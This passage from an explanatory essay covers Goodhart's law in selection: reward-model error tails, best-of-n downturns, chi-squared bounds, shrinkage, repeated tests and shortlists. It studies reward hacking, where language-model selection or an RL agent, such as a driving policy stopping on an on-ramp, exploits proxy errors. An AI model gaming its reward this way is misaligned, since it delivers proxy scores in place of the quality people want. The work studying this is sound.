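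Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never write it. Changing Llama to produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.019. (They print 0.026, but their own figures give 0.019.) The same KL divergence would allow best-of-n sampling with 1.7 million answers. The search therefore found no way to reach enormous scores with a small KL divergence, though a better search might.

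If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed could not have happened. Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and true quality are probably dependent, since answers with large errors may have features that the proxy rewards and people dislike. They also mention that the OpenAI reward models used by Gao and colleagues might have heavier tails than open models. Nobody has measured the tails of the OpenAI models in the same way, so it is unclear which explanation is right for the 2022 results.

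### Gaussian noise with unequal spread

Dependence can cause a downturn even if all the noise is Gaussian. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect. They assume that the scores of correct answers follow one normal distribution and those of incorrect answers another. Best-of-n sampling succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

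If both distributions have the same spread and correct answers score higher on average, the chance of success approaches 1 as n grows. If incorrect answers have the larger spread, it approaches 0, however much better correct answers score on average. A small n mostly compares the averages, but a large n compares the tails. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

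n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. At 1.25 it is about 3,000, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹. A modest difference in spread can therefore be harmless in practice or ruin selection at small n. The formula leaves out the share of correct answers, so it gives only the order of magnitude. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models are consistent with this account.

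Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Whether or Where?* for goals that can take any value within a limited range. In one set of simulations, they gave worse answers noisier scores. The average goal clearly turned down in four of the six settings. In the worst one, it fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak, to below the average for a randomly chosen answer. In one of the failing settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. If the proxy and the goal were jointly normal, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.86, and selection would be safe.

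Ordinary tests of a reward model average over all answers, so they miss problems among the highest-scoring ones. When the highest-scoring of n answers is selected, its score quantile u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the best of 64 answers comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. Gui and colleagues show that the average goal value of the selected answer can fall as n grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

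### How common the downturn is

Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used public data in which each prompt has 32 answers, each marked right or wrong by a program or an answer key. Combining 13 reward models with five tasks gave 65 cases. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code, and in four the drop was statistically clear.

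| Reward model, on the coding task | Best n | Fall in share correct from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus showed a clear rise followed by a fall. For the other three reward models, selection did harm from the start, so their scores were never good measures on this task. A Gaussian model with a negative correlation would roughly describe these three.

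The Starling result also limits what we can conclude from the tail measurements. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in a Starling reward model the same size as Starling-7B, yet selecting with Starling-7B harmed results on code. Across the 65 cases, the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where harder selection did harm, because it does not measure whether the high-scoring answers are right.

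Downturns were rare in these data, but this is only partly reassuring because selecting from 32 answers gives a KL divergence of 2.5, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 10. In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each mathematics problem, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.5. None of the four reward models showed a statistically clear downturn when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer, but a control test suggested that the input format, not just the missing question, may have been responsible.

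Other researchers did find a downturn on one of the same benchmarks, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on which reward model is paired with which language model, as Gui and colleagues found for code.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling suffers from such failures when n is large. The proof cannot apply to every reward model, since a model with independent Gaussian noise is a counterexample. It is better read as showing what can happen when the errors are unrestricted.

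### Errors on rare and on excellent answers

Unusual answers are a likely source of dependent errors. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), reward models sometimes switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one as n grew. The incorrect answers with the highest scores tended to be ones that the language model rarely gave. The proposed explanation is that the reward model scores such answers inaccurately because its training data contained few of them. A larger n produces more of these answers. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, although a rare answer may also be selected just because its error is large.

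Reward models also have more trouble ranking excellent answers than ordinary ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied scores based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Scores from the initial rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66.2% of lower-quality pairs of answers but only 40.3% of high-quality pairs. Adding criteria based on four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement on the high-quality pairs to 49.2%.

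The Gaussian model predicts such a drop, but agreement should never fall below 50% if the proxy is positively correlated with the true goal. Agreement could have been 40.3% because the rubrics reversed the order of the best answers, or because many pairs received equal scores and were counted as disagreements. The two groups of answers also came from different language models, so quality may not be the only cause of the difference.

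Optimizing a proxy can eventually lower the true reward even without random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small artificial environments, such as a grid of squares, on proxies that differed from the true reward in a fixed way. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. At first, an agent can often improve on both rewards at once. But the environment, unlike the Gaussian model, limits what an agent can achieve, and once the agent reaches those limits, further progress on the proxy may require giving up some true reward.

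### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward that applies even when the proxy's errors depend on the goal. The bound uses only the proxy's correlation ρ with the true reward in the starting population and the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). This divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting population, where w is the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability.

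For best-of-n sampling, the bound follows in three steps, with goal and proxy both standardised:

1. Write the proxy as ρG + √(1 − ρ²) · E, where E has variance 1 and no correlation with G before selection.
2. Selection raises the average proxy by ρ times the gain in G, plus √(1 − ρ²) times the gain in E.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in E is at most √χ². Hence

gain in G ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ) / ρ

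The bound does not assume normality or independence, but it is much weaker than the Gaussian prediction. For best-of-n sampling, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The next table assumes normally distributed scores and ρ = 0.9.

| Answers n | Gain in G, Gaussian model | Gain in G that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.26 | none |

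The guarantee disappears at about 58 answers for the very good proxy and at six for the mediocre one (ρ = 0.5). With more answers than that, a correlation measured before selection does not by itself rule out harm.

KL divergence cannot give a similar guarantee because it barely increases when very rare answers become much more common. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 standard deviations. This adds only about 1 to the variance of the error. If selection makes such answers 1,000 times as common, the average error rises by one standard deviation. The KL divergence is then about 0.006, while χ² is about 1.

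Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to reinforcement learning by comparing how often the old and new policies reach each situation and take each action. In one example, a driving policy earned a high proxy reward by stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. A χ² penalty strongly discourages such behaviour because the original policy so rarely did it.

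## What to do when the proxy no longer ranks the best cases

In the Gaussian model, a user who has one score per case, all equally noisy, cannot choose better by reordering the cases. To choose better, the user needs more information, either about how noisy each score is or from further measurements.

### Shrinking the scores

Multiplying equally noisy scores by ρ² corrects them for the optimizer's curse without changing their order. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each score toward the mean. William Cochran showed in *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951) that, for a fixed selected fraction, no rule achieves a higher average goal than ranking cases by their expected goal given the data. With equal noise, that means ranking by M, no matter how weakly M correlates with the goal among the top cases.

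Equal noise is rare in practice. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) calls the assumption "unsustainable in most applications", since batting averages rest on different numbers of at-bats and schools' average test scores on different numbers of students. If case i has noise variance εᵢ², its expected goal is

E[G | M] = M/(1 + εᵢ²)

Suppose one applicant has a score of 3 with noise variance 1, and another has a score of 2 with noise variance 0.1. Their expected goals are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/1.1 ≈ 1.8, so the applicant with the lower score is the better choice.

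*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to machine-learning methods that researchers have run several times. The weight on a method's average result is

(R/σ²) / (R/σ² + 1/τ²)

where R is the number of runs, σ² the variance between runs of that method, and τ² the variance of true performance between methods. The rest of the weight goes to the average of all methods. The paper also gives the probability that one method is truly better than another. For the two applicants, the same formula gives a 66% chance that the one with the lower score is better.

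The right ranking also depends on the purpose of the selection. The applicant with M = 3 has the noisier score, which leaves more uncertainty about the goal, so this applicant has a 12% chance of being in the true top 1%, compared with 5% for the other. *Invidious Comparisons* considers ranking by such a probability. A funder looking for one exceptional project might rank this way, while a university that wants a good average intake should rank by the expected goal.

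### Why the noisiest cases reach the top

Without shrinkage, selection favours the cases with the noisiest scores. *Fortune favors the bold* studies how a school's chance of having the highest average score depends on its size when all students come from the same population. Averages vary more when there are fewer students, so small schools turn up too often among both the best and the worst. The paper cites similar examples from Wainer, including small communities with apparently high rates of kidney cancer.

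*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian model with two groups of candidates. True quality has the same distribution in both groups and the scores are unbiased, but one group's scores are noisier. Selecting by raw score takes too many candidates from the noisier group when fewer than half of all candidates are selected, and too few when more than half are. The paper proves that selecting the same fraction of each group instead always raises the average quality of those chosen.

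The next table shows three rules applied to a pool in which half of the applicants have noise variance 1 and half have noise variance 0.1. The office admits the top 1%.

| Selection rule | Share of places going to the noisier half | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| highest raw scores | 89% | 1.88 |
| top 1% of each half | 50% | 2.21 |
| highest shrunk scores | 11% | 2.33 |

Shrinkage gives the best average but requires the office to know each noise variance and to treat equal scores differently. Selecting the same fraction of each group achieves most of the improvement, and the office doesn't need to know the variances. It might not help if the two groups differed in true quality or if the scores were biased.

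### Measuring more than once

A direct way to restore the correlation is to reduce the noise. Suppose the university gives each applicant k tests whose noise terms are independent and have the same variance, then averages the scores. (Here k is a number of tests, not the exponent of a power law.) The variance of the average noise is ε²/k, so

ρ_α = 1/√(1 + ε²/(kv))

To hold this correlation at a chosen level r, the university needs

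k = ε²r² / ((1 − r²)v)

tests per applicant. If r is the correlation ρ that a single test has in the whole pool, this reduces to k = 1/v for every proxy. At high cut-offs 1/v is close to z², which is close to 2 ln(1/α). The number of tests therefore grows only in proportion to ln(1/α).

| Selected fraction α | Tests needed to keep ρ_α at the original ρ | Tests divided by ln(1/α) | Tests needed to raise ρ_α from a mediocre test to 0.9 |
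|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 76 |
| 1% | 10.3 | 2.2 | 132 |
| 0.1% | 14.8 | 2.1 | 189 |
| one in a million | 28 | 2.0 | 360 |
| one in a billion | 42 | 2.0 | 533 |

Each time selection becomes ten times stricter, keeping the original correlation takes between four and five more tests. Using ten mediocre tests instead of one also raises the top 1%'s average score on the true goal from 1.33 to 2.34.

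El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether there is a principled way to decide how much to invest in a measure. The Gaussian model provides one when the budget is fixed. Suppose a funder can afford 200 mediocre assessments in total and wants to pick one project.

| Projects assessed | Assessments per project | Expected G of the chosen project |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.70 |
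| 20 | 10 | 1.64 |

*Common Selection Scenarios*, a collection of worked cases on gwern.net, argues that the number of candidates usually matters more than the correlation, unless the correlation is small or there are already many candidates. Both exceptions apply when the funder has 100 candidates and a mediocre assessment, so the funder gains more by assessing fewer projects more carefully.

If the measures differ in quality, a simple average can correlate less well with the goal than the best measure alone. Averaging the very good test with the mediocre one, both in units of the goal, gives a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the very good test alone. Weighting each test by the inverse of its noise variance gives 0.91.

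### When averaging fails

The calculation assumes that the tests do not share errors. If the noise terms of every pair of tests have correlation c, the variance of the average noise across k tests is ε²(c + (1 − c)/k), which never falls below cε². With mediocre tests and c = 0.2, the correlation among the top 1% cannot exceed 0.37, however many tests the university gives. The university cannot keep the correlation at 0.5 if it admits fewer than about 16% of applicants. Two examinations that reward the same coaching share errors, and so may two reward models trained on the same human judgements.

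El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the separate problem that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed member. Suppose one of ten tests has errors that exceed x with a probability proportional to x⁻⁴. For that test alone to raise the average by x, its error must be 10x, which is 10,000 times less likely than an error of x. But the probability still shrinks like x⁻⁴, so averaging delays the failure without preventing it. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's printed formula for the error of an average has 1/√n in front of the square root instead of the correct 1/n, which would imply that averaging equally noisy measures does not reduce the error.)

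They point to robust statistics for better ways of combining measures, such as taking the median. The median of five errors exceeds x only if at least three of them do. If the errors are independent and the probability that each exceeds x shrinks like x⁻⁴, the probability that their median does shrinks like x⁻¹². But the median is less precise than the average when the noise is Gaussian, with an error variance about 1.57 times as large when there are many tests. Majka and El-Mhamdi also see combining proxies as a promising remedy but leave the design of good rules to future work.

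El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest drawing one of several measures at random. An optimiser that maximises its expected score without knowing which measure will count in effect maximises the average of the measures, and the user has to compute only one. An admissions office doesn't get this benefit if the applicants already have their scores, because ranking them on one randomly drawn test gives only the gain from a single test.

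### Selecting in two stages

Giving every applicant many tests is expensive, and most of the effort goes to people with no realistic chance. The office can instead use a cheap proxy to make a shortlist and a better proxy to choose from it.

This works because the shortlist narrows the range of the first score much more than the range of the second. Suppose the office shortlists the top 10% on the mediocre test. Within this group, that test's correlation with G falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The very good test, whose noise is independent, still has a correlation of 0.88 with G. Even a second mediocre test with independent noise would have a correlation of 0.46, twice that of the first.

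Cochran derived the gain from such a procedure for normal variables. Let the standardised scores X₁ and X₂ have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the goal, and let the cut-offs be a and b. Then

E[G | X₁ ≥ a, X₂ ≥ b] = [ ρ₁ φ(a) P(X₂ ≥ b | X₁ = a) + ρ₂ φ(b) P(X₁ ≥ a | X₂ = b) ] / α

where α is the fraction that passes both stages. For a shortlist of 10% and a final intake of 1%:

1. The first cut-off is a = 1.28. Since the two scores have a correlation of 0.45, the second cut-off must be b = 1.96 to keep one tenth of the shortlist.
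2. An applicant exactly at the first cut-off passes the second with probability 0.061, and one exactly at the second passes the first with probability 0.327.
3. The two terms are 0.0053 and 0.0172. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives an average goal of 2.26.

The next table varies the length of the shortlist for 100,000 applicants and 1,000 places.

| Share shortlisted on the mediocre test | Very good tests needed | Average G of those admitted |
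|---|---|---|
| 1% (no second stage) | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.12 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.26 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 2.34 |
| 100% (very good test only) | 100,000 | 2.40 |

With a tenth as many of the very good tests, the office gets 87% of the improvement that testing everyone would bring. If it gave those 10,000 tests to randomly chosen applicants and admitted the best 1,000, the average would be only 1.58, compared with 2.26 using the shortlist. Also using the first score to choose from the shortlist raises the 2.26 average by less than 0.01, because the very good test already provides most of the information.

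Emelianov and colleagues also examine two-stage selection with unequal noise, where the true quality is known at the second stage. Equal selection rates at the first stage improve the final choice if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it is very long. For lengths in between, they may worsen the choice, but by much less than they improve it in the other cases.

Adding more stages does not always help. *Common Selection Scenarios* describes drug development as a pipeline in which the overall correlation is roughly rᵏ for k stages with correlation r. At r = 0.8, four stages would leave a correlation of 0.41. This formula is correct when each proxy predicts only the next one, but not when the stages are successive measurements of the same goal, because each measurement then adds information.

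### Drawing lots within the shortlist

If no better measure is available, the office could fill the places by lottery from a shortlist. The expected average on the true goal is then the same for the admitted group as for the whole shortlist. Drawing 1,000 people at random from the top 2% gives an average of 1.21 with the mediocre test and 2.18 with the very good one, compared with 1.33 and 2.40 for admitting the top 1%. If the shortlist has ten people for every place, the averages fall below those for the top 1% by 0.46 and 0.82.

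If the shortlist is c times as long as the number of places, with c not much above 1, the loss from a lottery is approximately ρ(λ − z) ln c. The loss is therefore small if the proxy is weak or the shortlist is short. It is also smaller at extreme cut-offs, where λ − z, the average distance of the selected scores above the cut-off, is small.

In the Gaussian model, the chance that the top scorer is truly the best falls to zero as the number of candidates n grows, but more slowly than 1/n, roughly like n^(−1/3) for the mediocre proxy. *Common Selection Scenarios* also notes that the chance falls, but says it approaches 1/n, the same as random guessing.

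Real data are often too noisy to identify the best cases with confidence. *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies* (2022) looked for cases in the true top 10%, allowing an error rate of 20%. Among participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, one method could select only 2%, and no method could select any of the treatments in the field studies. For American commuting zones, whose economic mobility data are much less noisy, the same method selected 12%. (A list can exceed 10% because some errors are allowed.) Candidates can still differ in expected value when it is unclear who is in the top 10%, so a user who cares about the average should still prefer the higher shrunk score unless a lottery has other benefits.

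### Stopping early

Choosing at random from the shortlist is equivalent to stopping at the shortlist's cut-off. Under independent Gaussian noise, this always lowers the average goal, so the only reason to stop early is that the gain from further search doesn't justify the resources it takes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest stopping near the top ε. With the very good test, that means keeping the top 48%, whose average goal is only 0.74, compared with 2.40 for the top 1%.

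With heavy-tailed noise, stopping early can prevent the average goal from falling back toward the population mean. A lottery among cases above a moderate cut-off also protects against this, because a case scoring 50 has the same chance of selection as one just above the cut-off. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that a bounded reward function prevents the catastrophic outcome in their theorems on reinforcement learning. These limits are worthwhile if extreme scores are likely to be errors, but the goal may also be heavy-tailed, in which case a cap discards the most valuable cases.

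### What a user can check

It is hard to determine from data whether a tail is heavy or light, and Kwa and colleagues' result for Starling was ambiguous. A plot comparing Starling's scores on 30,000 random inputs with an exponential distribution had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. Even 30,000 inputs include only 30 from the top 0.1%.

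Measuring the same cases twice gives direct evidence about the noise, not just the proxy. If the two scores have independent noise with mean zero and equal variance:

- Their difference contains no G, so its tail reveals the tail of the noise.
- Their correlation in an unselected sample is ρ², so the user can estimate ρ without observing the goal.
- The average second score at each value of the first equals the expected goal there. In the Gaussian model it rises along a straight line. If it levels off or falls near the top, harder selection has stopped helping.

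None of the three checks detects errors that both measurements share. The user can detect these errors only by observing the goal itself for some high-scoring cases, preferably at several cut-offs. Comparing averages takes fewer observations than estimating a correlation. With the mediocre test, about 60 observations from the top 1% and 60 from the top 10% give an 80% chance of detecting that the goal is higher on average in the top 1%. Detecting the remaining correlation within the top 1% takes about 260. If retests replace observations of the goal, the comparison of averages needs about 290 cases in each group.

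Such a comparison supports selection only up to the strictest cut-off the user has tested. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list the remaining difficulties as open problems: samples of the noise are often biased, and it is hard to tell whether the noise is independent of the goal. A user who has checked the top 1% can raise the cut-off in steps, measure the goal again at each step, and stop when its average no longer rises.
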